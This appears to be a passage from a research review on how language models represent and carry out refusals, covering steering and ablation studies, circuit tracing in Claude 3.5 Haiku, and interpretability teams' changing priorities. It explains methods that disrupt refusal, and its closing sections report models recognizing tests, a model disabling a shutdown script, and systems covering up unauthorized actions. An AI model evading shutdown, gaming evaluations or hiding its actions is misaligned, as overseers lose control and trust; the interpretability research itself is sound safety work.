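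The choice of rows mainly affected the model's other abilities. When Arora and colleagues selected the same share of weights with an older scoring method, the harmfulness score still rose to 95.8, but instruction following fell to 47.5%. Refusal is therefore easy to disrupt, and this 1% of weights may not be the only set that would work. The result also does not show that freezing these weights would protect the model during fine-tuning, and Wei and colleagues had gained little protection from freezing a much larger set.

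How developers train for safety may also affect how separable the change is. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) taught instruction-tuned models to refuse more reliably, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA, the low-rank method described in the previous section. In Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA cut the success rate of one set of prompts designed to get around refusal from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the model's general knowledge score fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Full training on the same safety data also made the model refuse, but its knowledge score fell to 9.3%. The similarity between the main directions of the update and those of the original weights was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with full training.

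Mou and colleagues take this as a sign that LoRA stores safety in a subspace of its own. But they compared the safety update with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues found the overlap by comparing it with updates for useful skills. LoRA also normally starts from a random matrix, and random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles to almost every other direction. The random start can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA updates for finance and programming were more similar to the original weights than the safety update was.

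An update that occupies few directions can still share them with other functions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) finds that the gradients that restore refusal after harmful fine-tuning lie in a low-rank subspace, and that a single example gives nearly the same direction as a whole batch. Refusal can therefore be repaired with little data, but this doesn't show what else those directions do.

Some newer defences rely less on finding directions that serve only safety. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts each fine-tuning step so that the outputs of selected MLP matrices on harmful prompts stay the same. The method requires specifying which inputs to protect, but it doesn't require the protected directions to serve only safety. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) treats safety and general learning as overlapping in the original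 weights, and aims to separate them by describing the weights in different coordinates.

The effect of fine-tuning may be separable in the activations even when it is not separable in the weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied models that begin to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning. Removing one subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented this, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate of misaligned answers at 27.5%. Removing the same subspace from the weight gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, had no effect.

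## From detecting harm to refusing: a circuit traced in three models

Comparing weights shows what safety training changed, but not how a model gets from reading a harmful request to declining it. A model can recognize harm and still answer, so researchers have looked for detection and refusal separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025; not the Zhao team that searched for safety neurons) found distinct signals for harmfulness and refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, then looked for the attention heads that connect detection to refusal. When Frank removed the leading head from one model, the model still refused nearly everything.

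### Two signals at two tokens

The chat template adds a few closing tokens after the user's request. The model has processed the whole request both at the request's last token and at the prompt's last token. Zhao, Huang and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the closing tokens were missing, which suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens.

At both the last token of the request and the last token of the prompt, activations for harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and those for harmless requests that it answered formed another. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the refused harmful ones at the end of the request, but closer to the answered harmless ones at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The clusters therefore reflected whether the request was harmful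 at the first position, and whether the model was about to refuse at the second.

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their refusal direction, taken from the template tokens, represents refusal or harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that in Llama 2, its cosine similarity with a harmfulness direction taken from the end of the request is only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't tell the two apart from refusals alone. They therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". When the request was harmless, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". When the request was harmful, adding the refusal direction produced "No", although a direction representing harm should have produced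 "Certainly".

The test separates the refusal direction from harm, but it does not show that the direction represents a decision to decline, because "No" is also a typical refusal word. In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accept that the direction may work at a shallow level by making such words more likely. They also report that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, which would be consistent with several harm detectors leading to a similar response.

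The harmfulness signal also survived when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, so a model that has stopped refusing may still detect harm. A classifier that read this signal in Qwen2 detected 75% of persuasively phrased harmful requests, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to screen requests. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that detecting harm leads more reliably to refusal.

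### The same content detected, different answers given

The gap between detection and response is easier to see in political censorship, because developers have trained models to respond differently to the same subjects. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested nine open models from five developers on questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet. In every model, a probe perfectly separated 24 sensitive prompts from 24 controls at every layer tested.

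That result means little by itself, because probes also separated food from technology perfectly and even learned randomly assigned labels without error. With 4,096 numbers in each activation, a classifier can divide 48 prompts in any way. Frank therefore trained the probes on five political topics and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer was 94 to 100% in eight models, while probes trained on random labels fell to chance on unseen prompts. But the control prompts were about other subjects, so the probes may have detected Chinese politics rather than its sensitivity.

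The models' answers differed widely. Human reviewers assessed 128 Chinese-language answers from four models. They found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, accurate information in 88% of GLM-4-9B's, and evasion in 59% of Phi-4-mini's. Probes on held-out topics were at least 93.8% accurate in all four models.

Frank calls the step between detection and response routing, the learned process that turns detected content into a particular kind of response. Removing the political direction from the activations produced accurate answers in three of four models, while the fourth answered with the wrong historical events. Directions taken from one model did not work in another. Counting refusals can miss a change in routing. Across three generations of one model family, refusals fell from 25% to zero while the answers moved closer to the official Chinese account.

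### Four tests for a gate

*How Alignment Routes* looks for the attention heads that carry out this step. Frank proposes that an early "gate" head starts the routing and that later "amplifier" heads strengthen the signal towards refusal. The study applies four methods to Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using pairs of sensitive and control prompts.

Output attribution measures how much a head directly favours refusal words over the start of a normal answer:

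attribution = x_sensitive · d − x_control · d

Here x is what the head adds to the residual stream at the last prompt token, and d points from the first word of the normal answer towards a set of refusal words. This method finds heads that write to the output, but it misses heads that work by influencing other heads. The head Frank identifies as the gate, head 17 in layer 17, ranked only 292nd of Qwen's 1,152 heads on 120 pairs of prompts.

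Directional intervention changes a head's activation z along a direction q associated with sensitive content:

z′ = z − 5(z · q)q

Frank then measures whether the control prompt's answer becomes more likely after the sensitive prompt. The factor of 5 reverses the component along q and makes it four times as large, rather than just removing it. The method shows that a head can influence the answer, but the change it applies may be much stronger than any that ordinary prompts produce. On 24 pairs in Qwen, a head in layer 22 had the largest effect and the gate had the sixth largest.

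Activation interchange uses activations that the model does produce. Let ℓ(s) and ℓ(c) be the average negative log-probability per token of the control answer after the sensitive and the control prompt. Frank swaps one head's activations between the two prompts and computes

necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s with the head from c)] / [ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)]
sufficiency = [ℓ(c with the head from s) − ℓ(c)] / [ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)]

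These scores are based on the probability of a text, unlike those in the first section, which are based on refusal rates. In Qwen, the gate's necessity was 1.13% and its sufficiency 0.34%. If ℓ(s) were 3.00 and ℓ(c) 1.00, the first swap would lower ℓ(s) to about 2.98, and the second would raise ℓ(c) to about 1.01. The effect is small but unlikely to be chance, because none of 10,000 random reassignments of signs matched the combined result. Frank applied this test only to the top ten Qwen heads from the directional intervention, so a stronger gate could exist among the other 1,142.

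The fourth method, knockout, sets the gate's output to zero and repeats the output attribution for selected later heads. It can show that these heads depend on the gate.

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

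In each model, knocking out the gate moved one later head towards refusal instead of away from it. In Phi, this was the head that Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier, which does not fit a simple chain from gate to amplifiers but would fit self-repair. On 20 pairs in Qwen, knocking out the gate reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.51%. Knocking out each of ten random heads at similar depths reduced them by 3.91% on average, more than a third of the gate's effect, and by 7.66% for the most influential head.

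Attention heads are also only part of the route from detecting harm to refusing. In a separate interchange test on Qwen, scored by the detection signal instead of the control answer, the leading MLP layers had larger effects than the gate. Frank has not yet broken these layers down.

Nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, were tested with the first three methods but not the knockout. Their leading heads had necessity scores of 1.0 to 4.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B, one way of screening for candidate heads pointed to layer 77 and another to layer 26, so the location depended on the search method.

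### Refusals with the gate removed

None of the four methods measures how often a model refuses. Qwen refused only 9 of 120 political prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen, so its circuit may have more to do with how the model words its answers on sensitive subjects than with refusing. Phi refuses harmful requests consistently, and Frank tested it by altering groups of heads. Frank first counted refusals automatically, then had people rate a separate set of answers blind.

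| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals, automated count | Refusals, human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 33 of 33 |
| Gate only | 30 of 30 | 32 of 33 |
| Group in layer 13 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 33 |
| Group in layer 16 | not tested | 30 of 33 |
| Top ten heads across layers | not tested | 8 of 33 |
| Mixed group of 26 heads | 18 of 30 | 14 of 33 |

Phi can evidently refuse without its gate, although there are too few human ratings to rule out a drop in refusals of up to 15 percentage points. Altering heads in several layers at once had a large effect. With 26 heads altered, refusals fell by 58% in the human ratings and 40% in the automated count. Altering ten heads left fewer refusals than altering 26 (8 compared with 14), but the difference could be chance.

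These results support Frank's conclusion that control over refusal is spread across layers. They don't establish that the chosen heads have a special role, because no condition altered ten random heads for comparison. Wang and Veitch's experiment with truthfulness shows why that comparison matters. The raters judged only whether an answer was a refusal, so they would have counted an incoherent answer as a non-refusal.

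The link between circuit and behaviour is even weaker in Gemma. Its gate had the highest necessity score of the three, yet altering all the selected groups of heads at once reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30. In Phi, after Frank accounted for differences between the interventions, the change in an internal sensitivity signal did not predict which individual requests the model would stop refusing. Frank wrote both studies alone and funded the circuit work personally, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

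### A persona that suppresses refusal

Even a strong refusal signal may not lead to a refusal if something later in the model overrides it. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, report this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a "compliant persona" direction from the difference between a model's activations when told to answer fully and when told to withhold information. They added this direction at layer 20, then removed it at various layers, and counted refusals of 313 harmful requests.

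| Intervention | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, with removal at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Added, with removal at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, with removal at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, with removal at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Added, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

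Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts in a band of late layers, where the model turns the refusal signal into words. Part of that pattern follows from the experiment's design, because the persona enters at layer 20. Removing it there cancels it immediately, and removing it at layer 18 is too early to have any effect. The stronger evidence is that removal at layer 22 restored most refusals while removal at layer 24 restored far fewer, which suggests that much of the persona's effect on refusals occurs between those two layers.

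As further evidence, Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction. Adding it at layer 14 left Llama's refusals at 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22 brought them back to 42.8%. But adding it early seems to have disrupted the answers in another way. Llama Guard rated 98.1% of them unsafe, yet a second judge found almost no harmful information in them. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction early can cause a separate failure, and they do not base their main claim on it.

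It is also doubtful that the direction represents a persona. Several of the instructions on the withholding side explicitly told the model to refuse or deflect, so the direction may represent willingness to answer. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only weakly negative (−0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen), so it is not simply refusal reversed. It also did not make Llama reliably compliant, since 56% of the answers were neither refusals nor harmful, a category made up mostly of incoherent or irrelevant text.

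### When the model writes before it answers

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the final answer, and they could settle on a refusal anywhere in that text. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four such models write five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), then compared how much the scores varied across all answers to a prompt with how much they varied among answers that shared a chain.

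Fixing the chain reduced the average standard deviation from 0.212 to 0.108 in a Llama model and from 0.230 to 0.118 in a Qwen model, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model whose output they were trained to imitate. It fell from 0.105 to 0.065 in Qwen3-8B, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies.

Some of this reduction would occur even if the reasoning had no influence. If one answer in 25 complies fully and the rest refuse, the overall standard deviation is 0.196, but the average within the five groups is only 0.08 because four of them have no spread. This effect cannot explain the near-total drop in GPT-OSS-20B, or the prompts where some chains were always followed by refusal and others always by compliance. For those prompts, the written reasoning largely settled the outcome.

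Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 such prompts for each of two models, cut off the reasoning after each sentence and let the model continue from there. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome was usually fixed within the first few sentences and often after the first. Two opening sentences that meant nearly the same thing could lead to different outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

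Ri, Panigrahi and Arora argue in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) that reasoning usually has little effect on whether a model refuses. They trained probes on activations at the first reasoning token in four models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Given one request the model would refuse and one it would answer, the probes ranked the two correctly 84 to 95% of the time. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, close to where Zhao, Huang and colleagues had found refusal. Turning reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97% of prompts.

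The two studies are compatible. Most requests are clear enough for the model to settle the outcome almost at once, but Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests where it did not. A probe may also predict an outcome that is not yet fixed, if the signal it detects only makes one kind of reasoning more likely.

Other work suggests that refusal depends on both activations and written reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that a distilled model's existing reasoning made its refusals harder to change by steering. Reasoning that the model wrote under steering still affected the answer after the steering stopped. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* identifies three separable directions in GPT-OSS-120B, for harmfulness, refusal and the match between the prompt and the reasoning.

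### Parts of the model or stages of a process

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025), a short preliminary study, divides refusal into three stages, based on Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction. On this account, a model first computes whether to refuse, then writes the result along the refusal direction, and finally turns it into words. The researchers found features in earlier layers of Gemma 2 2B that influence the refusal direction. For example, strengthening a feature for infectious disease made the model decline a harmless laboratory question because of a "potentially dangerous pathogen". They tested only three handwritten prompts.

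The account has reasonable support as a description of stages, because models can detect harm and still answer, and fine-tuning can change the response while leaving detection almost intact. Outside safety, *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) finds that models detect when a mathematics or coding question has no valid answer but answer it anyway, and attributes this to a failure of routing.

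The evidence that each stage is a separate part of the model is much weaker. If routing were a separate module, removing it should stop refusals and leave other abilities intact. Removing Frank's gate does not stop refusals in Phi, and removing the larger groups of heads has not been shown to leave other abilities intact. Frank's earlier study describes routing as "a functional abstraction", inferred from the effects of interventions, and the circuit study does not give good reason to claim more than that.

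The boundary between routing and expression is also unclear. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tests whether two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B come from two circuits or from two detectors that feed one shared mechanism. Ablating content-safety features at layer 20 mainly affected safety refusals, but ablating them at layer 31 also affected the other kind. The layer 31 ablation changed the wording too, from first-person refusals to third-person warnings. These results fit a shared final stage, but the same layers could contain two overlapping circuits.

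Reasoning models make it even harder to assign the stages to fixed layers, because the words the late layers produce become input for the early layers at the next token. A sentence in the chain of thought that calls the request dangerous expresses the model's response so far and is also new evidence of harm for the model to detect. A claim that such a model refuses at a certain layer is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the token.

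## How refusals were traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Frank looked for attention heads that connect the detection of harm to refusal. Researchers at Anthropic tried to trace every step from the words of a request to the first word of the refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found several routes to refusal in the model, and in one case the trace stopped before it reached the cause.

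### A replacement with readable parts

Single MLP neurons are awkward steps for such a trace because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. It uses a large dictionary of features, as a sparse autoencoder does, but it reads what goes into the MLPs and predicts what comes out:

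a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))
ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and the matrix E(ℓ) reads the features from it. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, giving the feature activations a(ℓ). The prediction ŷ(ℓ) for the MLP's output sums the contributions of features in this layer and all earlier layers. One feature can therefore replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. Training minimizes the difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real output, with a penalty that keeps the number of active features low.

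The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs with the best transcoder. On prompts that the original model completed correctly but without high confidence, the replacement model predicted the same next token only half the time.

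To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model by adding whatever the transcoder missed in each MLP output as an error node and by keeping the original model's attention patterns on that prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but it may compute that output through different steps.

### Edges and error nodes

An attribution graph shows how the corrected replacement produces one token. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidates for the next token. The edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

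A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) the weight of the connection. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up to the target's input. Suppose, as an invented example, that a "harmful request" feature receives 1.5 from a weapons feature, 0.3 from a feature for requests for instructions, −0.2 from a feature for fiction and 1.4 from an error node. Its total input is 3.0, and nearly half of it has no explanation. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the trace stops there.

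Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't explain why an attention head attended to a particular position, only what information it carried from there to a token. Frank proposes that a head starts the routing towards refusal, but such a head would not appear as a node in the graph.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. They then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand.

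The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test its main findings in the original model. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated features for California, Haiku's completion changed to "Sacramento". Suppressing a feature in these tests often means setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a stronger intervention than ablating it.

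Across many pairs of features, the influence of one on the other in the graph predicted the effect of ablation fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the replacement model and the original responded similarly to a change one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a long chain in a graph is less trustworthy than any single link in it.

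### From particular harms to a harmful request

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku. The first refusal they traced required an inference. Haiku writes an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers traced the graph back from that word.

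Each graph covers only one prompt. To see what refusals have in common, the researchers also estimated how strongly features influence each other across many texts, and built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench. Several dozen features consistently influenced refusals and were strongly connected to one another.

Some of these features respond to a particular danger, such as backdoors in hacking, and are active mostly in ordinary text. They feed into "harmful request" features, which activate refusal features deeper in the model. The "harmful request" features respond to many kinds of harm and are active mostly in conversations with a user. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned the separate concepts of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connected them to a new, general concept of a harmful request.

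This arrangement might help explain why the regions Li and colleagues found varied with the topic of the questions. Requests about drugs and requests about violence would activate different features at first and many of the same ones later. The refusal features fell into several loose groups, which Lindsey and colleagues consider more compatible with a cone of directions than with a single direction.

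The evidence that fine-tuning built the general concept is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues point out that transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. But a transcoder learns features for the text it is trained on, so these would miss features that are active mainly in conversations, whether those features came from pretraining or fine-tuning. Since base models already refuse some harmful requests, comparing the same features in Haiku and its base model would be a more direct test.

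The estimated connections also reflect how much features are active together, not only the weights between them. Two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, so the researchers multiplied the weights by a measure of how much the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues report that this strongly changes which connections look important. A strong link between two features may therefore partly mean that their topics tend to occur in the same texts.

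### Refusing by default

Refusals for lack of knowledge follow a different pattern. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it has no reliable record of him. The graph contains "can't answer" features that receive input from features active in any conversation with a user, so declining appears to be Haiku's default. For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the known-person and known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a sport more or less at random.

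The same mechanism can produce errors. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named one that he had not written. His name had weakly activated the features for known people, and suppressing those features strongly enough made Haiku decline. Contrary to prediction, activating the features for unknown names on the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline to answer. Most of the other effects required interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

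A safety refusal thus seems to need a signal of harm to start it, whereas a refusal for lack of knowledge is the default unless a signal of familiarity stops it. The two could still share a final stage, such as the one other researchers reported in open models.

### Two routes in one answer

The clearest example of competing routes that Lindsey and colleagues found was a disguised request for instructions to make a weapon. Haiku refused the direct version at once. The graph for that refusal ran from the name of the weapon, through features for making it and for dangerous requests, to the general refusal features. Haiku began to answer the disguised version, then stopped and refused.

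At the start of that answer, Haiku had no internal representation of the weapon. It assembled the name piece by piece, and nothing combined the pieces before they appeared in the text. Even after writing the name, it did not refuse immediately. The researchers suspected that Haiku had not yet connected the weapon with the request for instructions. To test this, they activated a feature for making the weapon at the point where the name appeared, using ten times the strength it later reached. This activated the harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse at once. Activating more general features for the weapon raised the probability of a refusal to 6% at most.

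Once Haiku had written down what it was explaining, it was more likely to continue than to refuse, but it had about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal mid-sentence. Grammar and consistency favoured finishing the sentence, and the refusal came at the beginning of the next one. There the harmful-request features combined with features for a new sentence to produce "However". Another cluster of refusal features made "However" less likely and a plain refusal beginning with "I" more likely.

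When the researchers suppressed the new-sentence features and kept the attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly refused directly, without "However". When they let the attention patterns change in response to the suppression, Haiku continued to comply. An essential part of the switch to refusing therefore depended on attention, which the graph could not show.

Almost every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues examined involved several such routes, sometimes reinforcing and sometimes opposing one another. Removing a feature can therefore strongly affect one refusal but not another, depending on which other routes are active. This makes it harder to locate refusal in one part of Haiku, even if every traced route is real.

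### A refusal with an unexplained cause

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), a series of informal research notes, described a related request that Haiku had refused. It asked for the same instructions, but with the word "bomb" written in an unusual way. The researchers had meant to use it as a baseline and expected Haiku to refuse it for the same reason as the direct request, though perhaps slightly less strongly.

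The graph partly resembled those of the other refusals. Haiku put the word together, which activated features for weapons, then features for harmful requests, and finally the opening "I". But the features for making a bomb, which had driven those other refusals, were missing. The word "make" had hardly any influence, and the general bomb features activated the harmful-request features directly.

Those bomb features could not be the whole cause. The most plausible candidate among them was even more active when a user asked, in normal spelling, how to detect a bomb, and Haiku answered that question. When the researchers set this feature aside and traced the harmful-request features further back, they found mostly error nodes.

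The graph still supported the prediction that replacing "make" with "detect" would not change the outcome, since "make" appeared to have so little influence. Haiku did refuse the harmless version, opening with almost the same sentence as before, which declined to give advice about creating explosives. It also refused an ordinary question about detection in which only the word "bomb" was written in the unusual way. Further tests of Haiku's answers confirmed that writing the word this way made refusals more likely. Without the graph, the researchers would probably have taken the two refusals for the same behaviour.

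The reply to the harmless version was also wrong about what the user had asked. The researchers built another graph for the word "creating" to find out why. It suggested that after writing "I do not provide", Haiku combined the topic of bombs with something it would plausibly decline to do. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features for saying "bomb", the refusal continued with "identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups". When they suppressed the refusal features instead, the sentence continued with "bomb detection", which describes the request correctly but is not something Haiku normally refuses. The stated reason for a refusal may therefore result from its opening words and not describe what triggered it.

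Anthropic speculates that Haiku refused because the unusual spelling resembled attempts it had seen in training to get around refusals. If so, we might expect a feature for obscured text that feeds into the harmful-request features, but the researchers did not see one. The cause may lie in the error nodes.

Feature labels were another source of error. Some features in the graph looked specific to making bombs in the public sample of texts used to display them. When tested on more varied prompts, one of these features was just as active on a question about the slang meaning of "bomb", and it also responded to usernames and computer code. Anyone relying on the public examples would have concluded that Haiku had recognized a request to make a bomb after all.

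### A refusal feature that changes answers

The November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* examined a case in which Haiku withholds information without saying so. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When each question followed a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129).

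Guessing between two options would score 50%, and a model that consistently hid the right answer would score close to zero. The figure therefore suggests interference with the model's choice more than a reliable strategy of deception.

Haiku still appeared to distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. A feature for correct answers was more active on the right option in 93% of cases, even after a statement of harmful intent. To test whether a late stage of the model reversed a correct choice, the researchers examined attention heads that normally select the right option and carry it forward. These heads often attended to the wrong option instead, so the problem arose before any late reversal could take place.

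An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each token so far, and the better a key matches the query, the more attention that token receives. Normally, a feature for needing an answer contributes to the query and the correct-answer feature contributes to the key, which makes a good match. After a statement of harmful intent, a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect" also contributed to the query. In other texts, this feature is active when the model detects harm and offers the user an alternative. It weakened the match wherever features for detecting harm contributed to the key. At a typical head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refuse-and-redirect feature had almost no direct interaction with the correct-answer feature.

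Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature brought accuracy back to 93%, or about 120 of 129. Suppressing it only in the queries of certain attention heads in the middle layers had the same effect. The second result is stronger evidence because the intervention changes only the connection that the explanation depends on. Suppressing other features at the same heads would show how specific the effect is to this one.

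Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answers. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but only when the intervention started earlier and covered more layers. Anthropic suggests that Haiku may assess harm with several features spread over many layers, while the refuse-and-redirect feature can be switched off at a single layer. Error terms also interacted with that feature in ways the researchers had not worked out.

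The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even when they included the statements of harmful intent, so the behaviour arose in post-training. It is still unclear whether post-training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. The researchers found signs of similar interactions when users list medical symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, or ask for help with a fake invoice.

This is the most precise localization of the three studies, although Haiku answers every time and never refuses outright. The researchers found the mechanism by examining attention patterns, which the earlier graphs had kept fixed, so those graphs left the mechanism out.

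### How much of a refusal a graph captures

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what happens in the model. The cases show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how common they are. Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on it.

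A graph that people can read also leaves out a lot. Ameisen and colleagues score completeness by how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph. In one example, in which a model completed an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left after default pruning, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms would require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

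These gaps matter most when an inspection finds nothing. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous tendency, and that an inspection would detect it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would then lower the probability from 10% to 0.075/0.975, or 7.7%. If the inspection caught 95% of such tendencies, a clean result would lower it to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe to use. They write that if their present methods find no problems, this should change such an assessment only very modestly, because the methods could easily have missed one.

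### Two teams change their aims

Limits of this kind led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind to turn away from the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team would instead work on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, and measure its progress on tasks with a clear outcome. Nanda and colleagues argued that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, while the useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding.

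Their own work on sparse autoencoders was one reason. They had spent much of 2024 on this method, judging progress largely by how closely the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, without knowing what an error meant in practice. When they tried the method on concrete tasks, the results were often disappointing. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would handle unfamiliar data better, but this mostly turned out to be false. They still consider the method valuable for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and the graphs in the April study of Haiku were useful in the same way.

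Meanwhile, simple methods had solved important problems. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in some tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic subtracted one direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this steering. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for its part, sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

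Nanda and colleagues do not claim that ambitious reverse-engineering is useless or should stop. One objection in the discussion of their post was that major scientific advances often come from curiosity-driven work that nobody could have justified in advance by its likely impact. The team accepts that some researchers should work this way, though its members disagree about how many. But they expect basic research to attract more people than it needs, because researchers tend to enjoy it most.

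Anthropic's team made a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the preceding year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

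Lindsey's reasons have more to do with newer models than with failures of circuit tracing. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more of what it does. Claude and other systems had also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents need to know, often quickly, what a model was responding to when it acted.

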